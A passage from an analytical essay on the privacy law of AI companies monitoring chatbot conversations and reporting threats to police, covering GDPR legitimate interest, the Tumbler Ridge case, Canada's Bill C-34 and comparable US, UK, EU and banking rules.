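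Ignorance is the bigger obstacle to consent, since someone who has never heard of human review isn't choosing monitoring over privacy by staying with ChatGPT. A monitored service could fix this by offering monitored and unmonitored versions on its sign-up page, with a sentence on what users give up with each. Users who then picked the monitored version, perhaps because it was better or because they liked the idea of someone watching out for them, would have given fairly full consent.

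But if an alternative is good enough to make staying voluntary, a person planning an attack can use it too. In the example with a million users, the 95 could move to a service that can't read their conversations, even if the original company monitored everyone who stayed. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Marlinspike opposes AI companies' surveillance of their users. His objection is strongest if careful attackers leave and everyone else is still monitored. Not all attackers are careful, however. OpenAI's staff were able to flag the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations because the shooter was using ordinary ChatGPT.

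Limiting private modes to particular subjects, as Christakis suggests, would ease the conflict between privacy and safety. A private health mode could refuse to discuss weapons or building plans, so it would give a man worried about his headaches a good deal of privacy without helping an attacker much. It would work less well for poisons, because someone asking how much of a drug is fatal may be a poisoner, a suicidal user or a parent whose child has just swallowed some.

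## Monitoring on the ground of legitimate interest

People who plan to hurt others have little reason to opt in to monitoring, so a company that wants to monitor them needs a legal basis other than consent. In Europe, AI companies mostly use legitimate interest. Under the GDPR, this basis lets a company use personal data without consent if the use is necessary for a legitimate purpose and the person's interests and rights don't outweigh that purpose. It can also cover people who never saw any terms, such as a user's mother-in-law whose diagnosis comes up in a conversation. The company must take her interests into account even though she never agreed to let a reviewer read about it.

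### The three-step test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) sets out the test in its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, adopted on 10 November. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated interest that exists now and isn't speculative. It must need the data, meaning that no less intrusive method would reasonably achieve the same purpose just as effectively. It must then weigh its interest against those of the people affected, considering the monitoring's effects on them, their reasonable expectations and the safeguards that protect them. The company must do all this before monitoring starts and document its reasoning.

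The EU's Court of Justice applied the test to security cameras in *TK v Asociaţia de Proprietari* (2019). The owners of flats in a Romanian building had put cameras in the shared areas after burglaries and damage to the lift, and one resident objected. The court accepted that the owners had a real interest in protecting people and property. They had already tried an entry system with magnetic cards, which hadn't been enough. But the court also said they should consider whether the cameras could run only at night or obscure parts of the picture, so a real danger doesn't automatically justify every form of monitoring.

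Almost any lawful aim can pass the first step. In a 2024 ruling on a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the court confirmed that purely commercial interests can count, as Privacy Laws & Business' *New EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for comment* (2024) reports. That wasn't enough to decide the case in the association's favour, because it could have asked its members first, and they may not have expected to hear from a gambling company.

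*Intérêt légitime et RGPD* (Wery, 2026) describes the EDPB's final guidelines as more favorable to companies than the draft. They recognize commercial interests more clearly and let a company count the benefits of what it does. They also make clear that some legitimate interests carry more weight than others. This should help safety monitoring, since preventing a shooting matters more than selling a product.

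### The legal bases companies give

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which the company updated on 24 August, includes a table that matches its uses of personal data with legal bases. These are the entries most relevant to chats:

| What OpenAI does | Legal basis it gives |
|---|---|
| Answers a user's prompts | Its contract with the user |
| Uses past chats to personalize advertising | Consent |
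| Trains its models on chats | Legitimate interests |
| Monitors content to investigate violations of its terms | A legal obligation where one exists, otherwise legitimate interests |
| Alerts parents when a teenager may be in danger | Vital interests, which means protecting someone's life or physical safety |

European users can therefore stop OpenAI from using their past chats to personalize advertisements, although generic advertisements may still draw on the current chat. They can't refuse monitoring, which could affect them far more. This is because consent suits a use that a company can give up for anyone who refuses, as OpenAI can by showing generic advertisements instead. OpenAI also has little choice but to ask for consent, because the Court of Justice held in the *Meta* case that Facebook's users couldn't reasonably expect personalized advertising without their consent, even on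 a free service.

The table is less helpful to a user who wants to know why someone read her chat. OpenAI puts monitoring in the same row as keeping billing records and estimating users' ages, and lists several legal bases for the whole row. The basis matters because the GDPR lets people object to uses of their data based on legitimate interest, but not to those based on a legal obligation or vital interests. Unless OpenAI tells her which basis applied, she can't tell whether she has that right.

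An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* similarly lists detecting and preventing misuse, fraud and other violations of its terms among the company's legitimate interests. That version matched purposes with legal bases in a table. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, a 2026 revision has a new table. Google's general privacy policy for Europe has long been more explicit about referrals. It lists protecting Google's users and the public from harm as a legitimate interest, and mentions disclosing information to government authorities as one way of doing so.

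None of the three companies treats safety monitoring as something users consent to. They describe the monitoring in documents that users accept when they sign up, but in Europe they don't rely on that acceptance as their legal basis. This is more honest than claiming that users consented by signing up, provided that the monitoring passes the legitimate interest test.

### Whose interest a police report serves

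Stopping people from using its chatbot to write malware or plan a bombing is plainly in a company's own interest. A company also has an interest in its staff's safety, so when the men in San Francisco and South Korea threatened Anthropic, its reason for acting would have been easy to state under this test. (The GDPR didn't govern those cases, since it mainly protects people in Europe.)

A threat to a stranger is harder to classify. In the *Meta* case, the Court of Justice held that Facebook's owner had no legitimate interest of its own in sharing information with the police to prevent crime. Matheson's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interests* explains that the aim was legitimate in itself but unrelated to the company's commercial activity. But the GDPR's preamble states that a company has a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to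 the authorities in individual cases.

One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish between finding a danger and searching for one. A company may report a credible threat that it comes across while policing its own service, but it may not collect and scan everybody's conversations mainly to supply the police unless a law requires it to. The company can also rely on the interests of the person under threat, because legitimate interest covers third parties. OpenAI also claims to act for "broader society", which the GDPR's wording doesn't mention, but it doesn't need that claim when there is an identifiable victim.

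The EDPB has accepted voluntary searches by online platforms. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) concern the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries. In a report on its consultation, the EDPB (2026) notes that respondents welcomed its confirmation that legitimate interest may support a platform's own investigations to detect illegal content. This gives AI companies some support, but a message such as "my manager is going to regret it" usually isn't illegal. The user has also shown it only to a chatbot, while platform content can reach thousands of people.

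### Less intrusive means

The least intrusive protection is for the model to refuse to help. Refusing requires no report or reviewer, and if the model refuses reliably, it removes much of the danger the chatbot itself adds. But it doesn't protect the manager from a man who already has a gun.

A company can also study misuse without looking at individuals. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024) has a language model note what each conversation is about, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar conversations, and the model writes a title and a short description for each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few users, and a model checks the descriptions for private information before analysts see them. An analyst might learn that many people ask for help with spreadsheets, or that a group of accounts is producing spam, without reading any of their chats.

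Anthropic has also used Clio to find problems that a scan of single conversations would miss, such as a network of automated accounts that were writing spam to manipulate search engines. None of their conversations broke the rules on its own. To remove the network, however, the company had to trace the pattern back to the accounts, so aggregate analysis protects individuals only until someone needs to act against one of them. It is also poorly suited to finding a lone attacker, because Clio is designed to discard groups that are too small.

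Anthropic's Clio system could reduce the number of chats that people read. Anthropic used it to find that its classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their own résumés and others who were discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. Correcting such errors spares users unnecessary reviews. Clio also makes it hard to argue that staff need to read identifiable conversations to study general usage.

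A company could instead let software check every chat and never show one to a person. The software could display a helpline number, refuse further requests or slow an account down. This would protect users from curious reviewers, but software can't always distinguish a threat from a joke. The GDPR also gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions made only by software if these have legal or similarly serious effects. An automatic police report would almost certainly have such effects, and losing an account used for work might. Human review therefore protects users even though it intrudes on their privacy, and the case for having a person look before the company acts is stronger when the possible consequences are more serious.

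Necessity still limits what that person should see. A reviewer could start with the flagged message and a few lines around it, without the user's name. If the message was clearly a joke, the review would end. The reviewer could open older chats only after recording a reason, and a second team could learn the user's identity only if the company was considering a ban or a referral. The older Anthropic policy describes part of such an arrangement. Under it, the company separated flagged content from user IDs when it trained its safety models, but could reconnect them to enforce its rules.

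A company that reads more than this has to show that the extra reading makes people safer. No AI company seems to have published figures on how many attacks its reviews have prevented, or on how often reviewers needed a user's older chats to recognize a danger. CIPL (2024), a privacy think tank with corporate members, asked the EDPB to give companies room to pre-empt new kinds of fraud and cyberattack. A company can reasonably scan for these before anyone has been harmed. But almost any amount of reading might help to pre-empt something, so a company that relies on this argument should at least check afterwards whether the reading helped.

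### A million false alarms

The third step depends on how many harmless people the monitoring affects. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 100 seriously intend to attack someone this year. The monitoring software detects 90% of these 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag about a million, so only about one flagged user in 11,000 would be dangerous.

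These numbers are much worse than those for the chatbot with a million users in the discussion of opting in, because real threats are a thousand times rarer here. The software isn't bad, either. If each user sends 1,000 messages a year, a million false alarms amount to one for every million messages. Better software would help, but harmless users would still greatly outnumber dangerous ones:

| Share of harmless users wrongly flagged | Harmless users flagged | Harmless users flagged for each real threat found |
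|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | About 11,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | About 1,100 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | About 110 |

Reviewing the million false alarms at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 42 people, which a large company could easily afford. Cost therefore won't do much to limit how many chats such a company reads.

The balance depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. If a reviewer reads a few lines without a name attached, decides that the user is writing a crime novel and moves on, the harm is small, though not zero. Many people would accept a million such readings to find 90 people who were planning attacks. Someone who gives more weight to privacy could reply that the rest of the billion may become more guarded if they know about the readings. A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft guidelines on legitimate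 interest* reports that the EDPB raised a similar concern in its 2024 draft, warning that some security tools analyze the content of communications on a large scale, which can weigh heavily in the balance.

The balance is much less favorable for referrals to the police. Suppose the reviewers recognize all 90 real threats and wrongly refer only one of every 10,000 false alarms. The company would report 190 people, 100 of them harmless. If the reviewers wrongly referred one in every 1,000, it would report 1,000 harmless people. An unexpected visit from armed officers can frighten a family or end in someone's death, so a company should need much stronger evidence to call the police than to open a chat.

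False alarms are less of a problem when the danger is common. If a million of the billion users were at risk of suicide and the software had the same error rates, it would correctly flag 900,000 people and wrongly flag about a million. Nearly half of those flagged would need help. Many of them could get it from an on-screen message, which would do little harm to anyone flagged by mistake. The case for automated checks is therefore strong here, although a false alarm that sent the police to someone's home would do as much harm as when the danger is rare.

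All the inputs are invented, and a company could argue, perhaps correctly, that its own error rates are lower or that it sees more real threats. But it can't expect outsiders to accept its account of the balance unless it publishes those figures.

### What users can reasonably expect

Under the GDPR's preamble, one consideration is whether people could reasonably expect a use of their data at the time and in the context in which the company collected it. Most of the chatbot users Malki and colleagues surveyed had never heard of human review, so it is hard to say that they expected it, though nearly all thought it possible once asked. People can more reasonably expect scanning for obvious abuse, because they know that email services filter spam and social networks remove posts.

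According to the EDPB's 2024 draft, giving people the required information about a practice isn't enough on its own to make it one they can reasonably expect. A company therefore couldn't rely on the argument that users should expect whatever its privacy policy describes. If it could, it could justify almost any use of data as reasonably expected by adding a paragraph that hardly anybody reads. The company would benefit much as if unread terms counted as consent, without having to meet the GDPR's conditions for consent.

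European regulators considered a related argument in their *Report of the Work Undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (May 2024), which gave the preliminary views of the authorities investigating OpenAI. The taskforce said that a company may not make users responsible for compliance, because the principle of fairness forbids it to transfer the risks of its business to them. A company that offers a chatbot to the public should assume that people will sooner or later enter personal data.

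This limits what a company can achieve with a warning like Google's, which tells Gemini users not to enter confidential information. If a user describes her illness anyway, Google can't treat her as having given up her interest in keeping it private. It still has to weigh the privacy of the conversations people actually have with Gemini.

The taskforce wrote that companies should clearly tell users that their chats may be used for training, and treated this as relevant to the balance of interests. The same reasoning applies to monitoring. A prominent notice lets people adjust what they write, which counts in the company's favor, but the company still has to limit how much its reviewers read and how long it keeps the text. It should also say who the reviewers are. Christakis notes that companies often share chats with vendors for good reasons, such as safety audits, but that users typically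 can't find out who may see their conversations.

### Health and other sensitive data

The GDPR gives extra protection to some kinds of data, including data about health, sex life, religion, ethnic origin and political opinions. A company may use such data only if one of a separate list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interest isn't on that list. Passing the three-step test is therefore not enough when a chat mentions someone's depression.

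The rule applies to a great many chats. In the *Meta* case, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. It also held that the prohibition applies whether or not the company was trying to obtain sensitive information. Wang and colleagues found that a model could infer a sensitive fact about the user from nearly every simulated mental health conversation they studied.

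A company that monitors everyone would struggle to use the exceptions:

- Explicit consent would have to be freely given, and users can't refuse the monitoring.
- Protecting someone's life counts only if the person the data concerns is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This might cover a child, or perhaps an adult in an acute crisis, but not an ordinary user whose chat the software happens to scan.
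- A substantial public interest can justify the use, but only on the basis of a law. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018, for example, permits some uses of sensitive data to detect unlawful acts or protect people at risk.

Under the strictest reading of the rule, a passing reference to a migraine could make it illegal to scan a conversation for bomb threats. The same reading could make it illegal to filter spam from an email that mentions a migraine, which legislators are very unlikely to have wanted. A company can therefore reasonably argue that incidental contact with health data deserves more lenient treatment, particularly if software discards the text at once and nobody reads it.

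The reply doesn't work for monitoring that aims to find people at risk of suicide. The software looks for information about a user's mental health, and if it succeeds, the company creates a new record that the user may be suicidal. This is arguably the most benevolent kind of safety monitoring, because it is meant to help the user, but it needs a firmer legal basis than legitimate interest alone. Users choose to turn on OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, so the company could ask for their explicit consent when they do.

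### The right to object

When a company uses people's data on the ground of legitimate interest, they can object for reasons related to their particular situation. The company must then stop, unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests or it needs the data for a legal claim. It must also tell people about this right clearly and separately from other information. OpenAI's European policy mentions the right, as did Anthropic's older policy.

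An objection to safety monitoring can't always succeed, as an objection to direct marketing does, because attackers would object too. A company would say that preventing serious violence is a compelling ground for continuing to monitor, and it would usually be right. But if it gave everyone that answer, the right to object would have very little effect.

When a user objects to monitoring, the company should consider that user's situation. Suppose a crime novelist objects because the software has flagged her drafts six times and strangers keep reading her unpublished work. Her objection is a reason to change what happens after a flag, though not a good reason to stop scanning, since anyone could claim to be a novelist. One reviewer could handle all her flags, with a note that she writes fiction, and read only enough to see whether the latest chat was different from the earlier ones. A psychiatrist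 who discusses violent patients, or an abuse survivor who doesn't want to tell her story to strangers, might need other arrangements.

The GDPR also lets a person ask the company to restrict its use of her data while it considers her objection. The law makes an exception for protecting other people's rights, so the company could keep checking for threats while pausing less urgent uses of the data, such as training its safety models on flagged chats. Without this exception, an attacker could avoid monitoring for several weeks by filing a form. Pausing training would matter even to some users who have opted out of it. ThePrint reports that under Anthropic's policy, opting out doesn't cover chats flagged for safety review.

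A more basic difficulty is that people rarely know when to object. A user who never learns that someone has read her chat can only object to monitoring in general, without a particular situation to describe. The log of human access that Christakis recommends would help, because she could cite the reviews it lists instead of guessing that they had happened.

### The company as judge

Under the three-step test, the company initially decides whether its own interest outweighs its users' interests. It also chooses how to describe the danger, which alternatives to consider and how much weight to give to privacy. These judgments are difficult even for a disinterested person, and the company has a reason to favor monitoring. It may face lawsuits and bad publicity if it misses an attacker, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge, but hardly anyone will know if its staff read a million harmless chats.

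Some evidence suggests that companies are bad at weighing their own interests against those of the people whose data they use. PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* describes an EDPB review of cases about legitimate interest, in which most of the companies went wrong at this balancing step. The review shows that regulators check companies' reasoning and sometimes reject it. But companies whose practices reach a regulator are probably worse than average, so we can't conclude from the review that most companies get the balance wrong.

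A company that gets the balance wrong can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Regulators can demand its written assessment, and users can complain to them or go to court. But Wery reports that under the final guidelines, authorities shouldn't replace the company's judgment with their own when it has acted reasonably, and adds that it remains unclear how far they may go. If regulators are too deferential, a company with good lawyers could write a plausible assessment for almost any kind of monitoring, but overly strict review would leave companies unable to know in advance whether a sensible decision will stand.

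Some deference to a company is reasonable on technical questions, since it knows more than a regulator about how its classifiers fail. But it has no special expertise on questions of values, such as how many innocent people's chats it is worth reading to find one attacker. At the least, the company could publish its assessment without details that would help people evade the software. Outsiders could then see which alternatives it rejected and what error rates it assumed.

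### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Member state governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a simplification of the rules. The changes aren't law yet. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects this to happen in February 2027.

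The member states want the GDPR to state that companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Cornelißen points out that many companies already do this, although its legality has been disputed. Companies would still have to weigh their interest against the interests of the people affected. Safety classifiers are AI systems, so automated scanning might well fall under the new article, but it is harder to describe a person reading a chat as the operation of an AI system.

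The most useful part of the proposal for monitored users may be the right to object, which, according to Cornelißen, would apply to every use of personal data in AI, whatever its legal basis. If that included safety scanning, users could object even where a company relied on a legal obligation or vital interests, so it would matter less that OpenAI lists several bases together.

The member states also propose a narrow exception for sensitive data. It would cover data that ends up in training material incidentally. Companies that found such data would have to delete it, or keep it out of the model's answers if deletion was impossible. Software that searches chats for signs of suicidal intent looks for health data on purpose, so the exception wouldn't cover it.

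Privacy advocates think the proposal gives companies too much. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the member states want to make most uses of data easier, often at the expense of data protection. The Austrian campaign group noyb complains of "massive loopholes for AI" in *AI* (2026). These criticisms mainly concern companies that train models on people's data. They have less force against safety monitoring, which can already rest on legitimate interest. The new article wouldn't specify how many harmless chats a company's staff may read, or how sure they must be before they call the police.

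## Laws that require companies to detect or report danger

Under the GDPR's legitimate interest test, a company initially decides how many chats its staff read and when they call the police. A statutory mandate, which is a law requiring a company to detect, assess or report certain things, moves some of those decisions to a legislature. It doesn't depend on consent. In most American states, for example, a doctor who treats a gunshot wound has to tell the police even if the patient objects. Canada is considering new duties for chatbot companies, largely because of a mass shooting by someone whose conversations OpenAI's staff had discussed eight months earlier.

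### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Management decided not to, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) reports that OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the company said it had not identified credible or imminent planning.

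The user evaded the ban by opening a second account. In February 2026, aged 18, she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself. OpenAI contacted Canada's national police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), after learning of the shooting.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the province alleges that the company's review team recommended a referral and that its leaders refused to make one. If so, human review worked and the mistake came afterwards. No court has tested the allegation, and outsiders can't judge the reviewers' advice because OpenAI has refused to give the province the conversations.

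OpenAI changed its criteria within weeks. It told Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, in a letter that the new criteria were more flexible and that it would refer the same account under them if it discovered it today. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the changes "cold comfort", according to The Logic, and wanted federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon wanted OpenAI to go further and reassess, for possible referral to the RCMP, every message it had flagged in the past year.

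In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that "an apology is necessary", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026). Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits around the start of September, and The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports Eby's claim that OpenAI had walked away from mediation. OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia.

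The province contends in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It could have, but nobody knows what the police would have found in June 2025, or whether it would have given them legal grounds for action that would still have had an effect the following February. It is also easy, after an attack, to write criteria that would have flagged the attacker, but the same criteria will flag other people who described shootings and never meant to carry one out. Because real attacks are so rare, those people will probably be the large majority of those flagged.

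### Four things a law can require

A legislature that wants to prevent another such case has several options, and they affect users' privacy very differently:

- Scanning: the company must search conversations for certain content, including conversations it would otherwise have left alone.
- Reporting: the company must tell the authorities about certain content once it knows of it.
- A crisis protocol: the chatbot must respond to a user in danger, for instance with a helpline number, but the company needn't tell anyone.
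- Publishing criteria: the company must explain how it decides whom to report, but still makes the decision.

A duty to scan would have made no difference in the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI's software had already flagged the chats. A duty to report might have made a difference if the law had set a lower threshold than the company did. A crisis protocol might have put the user in touch with a counselor. If OpenAI had been required to publish its criteria, Canadians could have objected beforehand that reporting only "imminent" threats would exclude a person who wrote about gun violence for days without naming a date.

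A law that requires companies to report danger but not to look for it can backfire. A company that never looks has nothing to report, so a cautious legal department might advise looking less. Requiring companies to scan as well removes that option, but it means searching everyone's conversations.

### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Its best-known provision would keep children under 16 off certain social media services, but the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) also has a division on chatbots. That division would apply to publicly accessible chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, if they have enough users or the government designates them as a significant risk. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) points out that the bill's full scope is still unclear because regulations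 will set the number of users. The bill would very likely cover ChatGPT.

The bill's firmest duty on monitoring is a crisis protocol. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm themselves or do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation. It must then direct the user to a currently available crisis service where they can talk to a person. The man who wrote that his manager would regret it might therefore be referred to a crisis service, but the protocol doesn't require anyone at the company to read his message or report him.

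The bill also states that nothing in it requires a company to "proactively search content" for harmful material. This is a little misleading, since a chatbot can't interrupt a suicidal user without recognizing what she has written. The two provisions are compatible if the model recognizes the danger while composing its reply, which requires no reviewer or separate scan. But another section requires companies to keep all records necessary to show compliance, so a company that wants to prove it interrupted the right conversations may store more about users in crisis than it does now.

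The bill lets companies decide whether to call the police. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, must issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP and what information it should hand over. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. In Canadian law, reasonable suspicion means a possibility based on facts, not a probability, and the bill doesn't mention imminence. The guidelines could therefore recommend more referrals than OpenAI's old criteria allowed. However, they wouldn't cover threats to property, which Anthropic's privacy policy does.

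Each company would also have to publish a digital safety plan, including its criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying the police. The words "if any" mean that a company could comply by stating that it has none. The plan would have to give the number of notifications and name the agencies that received them. The public version may leave out confidential technical or commercial information, and it must leave out anything about notifications that could prejudice an investigation. A company that wants to keep its notification threshold secret could try to use either exception. The bill wouldn't require companies to disclose how many chats people read, or how many of the users reported to the police turned out to be harmless.

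The bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties but not conversations with chatbots, even though people tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a friend. It also requires companies to implement any measures that regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or injure. Those measures could plausibly include calling the police, so reporting could become compulsory in Canada without another vote in Parliament.

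Users would have little recourse if a company reported them. When a social media company takes down an image as child abuse material, the person who posted it can present their case and ask the company to reconsider. Under the chatbot division, users have access to a "resource person" who receives concerns and directs them elsewhere, but they have no right to be told about a referral or to contest it.

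Companies that break the rules face penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or C$10 million, whichever is greater, and larger fines for offences such as defying the regulator's orders, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), an advocacy group, objects that the bill would impose "unspecified" monitoring obligations on chatbots. That overstates the bill's text, which expressly imposes no duty to search, but it is a fair worry about regulations not yet written.

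### The Charter statement and the bill's progress

The Canadian government must publish a statement on how each bill it introduces affects the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The statement for C-34, which it tabled on 19 October, is the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). It lists section 8 of the Charter, which protects people against unreasonable searches, among the rights that the bill may affect. Under section 8, a law that authorizes a search must balance privacy appropriately against the state's aim and intrude no more than reasonably necessary.

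Section 8 of the Charter protects people from the state. A user would have trouble invoking the Charter at all when OpenAI reads a chat under its own terms, but the user would have a much better argument if a law made the company read the chat and pass it to the RCMP. Users can therefore have a constitutional protection against compelled monitoring that they lack against voluntary monitoring.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticizes the statement in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* (2026). He notes that most of the statement repeats the one for Bill C-63, an earlier attempt to regulate online harms that focused on social media. The new part concerns the age limit, which Geist says the government defends without citing evidence, case law or foreign comparisons.

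As of 5 December, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). One day of public testimony remained, and amendments were due in the new year. The bill still needs the approval of the full House and the Senate. The government has a majority, so the minister responsible will largely decide which amendments pass. The arguments MediaPolicy.ca describes are mainly about the age limit and the definition of hate, and none are about when a chatbot company should call the police, the question that Tumbler Ridge raised.

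### American laws on abuse images and companion chatbots

United States federal law requires online providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. The statute states that providers don't have to monitor users or search for such material, but many do, usually by matching hashes of uploads against those of known images. AI companies also report under this system. OpenAI says it made about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025.

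The mandate covering child sexual abuse images is the most established of its kind. It works tolerably well, partly because the images are illegal in themselves and a match with a known image leaves little to interpret. Errors become more likely when software judges something new. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a father who had photographed his toddler's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures and the company reported him. The police cleared him, but Google still wouldn't restore his account. Threats, like the father's photographs, require interpretation, because the same words can be a plan, a joke or a line from a novel.

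California and New York require crisis protocols. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to publish and follow a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must also tell the state each year how many such referrals they made, without identifying anyone. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and direct the user to help. Neither law requires companies to tell the police or a relative, or to use human review.

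Both laws define their scope by what a chatbot can do. California's covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. A general assistant like ChatGPT arguably qualifies. New York's definition requires, among other things, that the system ask unprompted questions about emotions, so the maker of a general assistant could more easily argue that the law doesn't cover its product.

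### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 goes furthest towards compulsory scanning. It lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. It also contains a duty to report such material to the National Crime Agency, but no general duty to report threats of violence.

Parliament designed the Act mainly for search engines and for content that users share. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with others on the service, or if it searches multiple websites. A private conversation between one person and a model could fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government announced it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

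The EU's best-known rules on scanning allowed it but didn't require it. European law protects the confidentiality of electronic messages, so in 2021 the EU passed a temporary exception that let messaging services scan for child sexual abuse. The exception was due to end in August 2024, but lawmakers extended it to 3 April 2026. It applied to messages between people, not to chats with an AI, for which companies rely on the GDPR's general rules.

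The temporary rules are still a useful model because they required companies that scanned to publish annual figures, including how often their software was wrong, which chatbot companies don't disclose. But when the European Commission reviewed the figures in 2023, it found them too incomplete and inconsistent to show whether the scanning was proportionate. A duty to publish therefore needs a standard format and someone to check the figures.

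Europe also has a less discussed duty to report. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. The Act forbids governments from imposing general monitoring on such services. A hosting service stores information at a user's request, and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot counts as one. If it does, companies already have a firmer duty to report threats in Europe than Bill C-34 would give them in Canada.

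| Law | Scan | Report | Crisis protocol | Publish | Covers one person's chat with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law on child abuse material | No | Yes | No | No | AI companies report under it |
| California | For suicidal thoughts, in effect | No | Yes | The protocol | Companion chatbots, perhaps general ones |
| New York | For suicidal thoughts | No | Yes | No | AI companions |
| UK Online Safety Act | If Ofcom orders it, for child abuse | Child abuse material | No | How the service protects users | Some chatbots, with an extension announced |
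| EU temporary rules (to April 2026) | Allowed | No | No | Yearly figures, with error rates | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | No | Threats to life or safety | No | Moderation reports | Disputed |
| Canada's Bill C-34 (proposed) | For expressions of crisis, in effect | Guidelines only | Yes | Criteria for calling the police, if any | Large or designated chatbots |

### Secret reports about bank customers

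Banks have had a much stricter duty for decades. An American bank must monitor its customers' transactions and file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury if it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. It usually has 30 days to file. The bank doesn't need the customer's consent, and it commits an offence if it tells her about the report. The law also protects the bank from being sued for filing it.

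Few people consider it a scandal that banks monitor accounts for money laundering, so the comparison supports the argument that monitoring AI conversations doesn't need consent. Someone who opens a bank account accepts that they can't use it to launder money in private, and one might say that someone who uses a chatbot likewise accepts that they can't use it to plan a murder in private. Banking law also deals with the concern that a warning would tip off the suspect, by forbidding the warning.

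But a chatbot company sees people's fears and private thoughts, while a bank sees names and amounts. Bank reports go into a database that investigators may consult months later, whereas police need to visit someone quickly after a report of a planned shooting. Keeping a report permanently secret from the person it concerns is harder to defend once police have met them, and it would rule out the log of human access that Christakis recommends.

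Banking rules also encourage companies to report too much, because a missed case can bring a heavy fine while a needless report costs the bank almost nothing. TD Bank agreed in 2024 to pay about $3 billion over failures to monitor for money laundering. American institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, presents a model in which heavy fines for missed cases lead banks to report so many customers that investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. Takáts considers two remedies, smaller fines and a fee for each report.

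### When a company will report too much

The same incentive applies to chatbots. Let p be the chance that a user will attack someone, L the company's loss if it doesn't report the user and the attack happens, and c the company's cost of reporting a user. A company that considers only its own money reports whenever pL is greater than c, so its threshold is p = c/L. If L is $10 million and c is $1,000 in staff time, the company will report anyone with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking. Nearly all of those people are harmless. If the company had to pay $100,000 to each harmless person it reported carelessly, its threshold for careless reports would rise to about 1 in 100.

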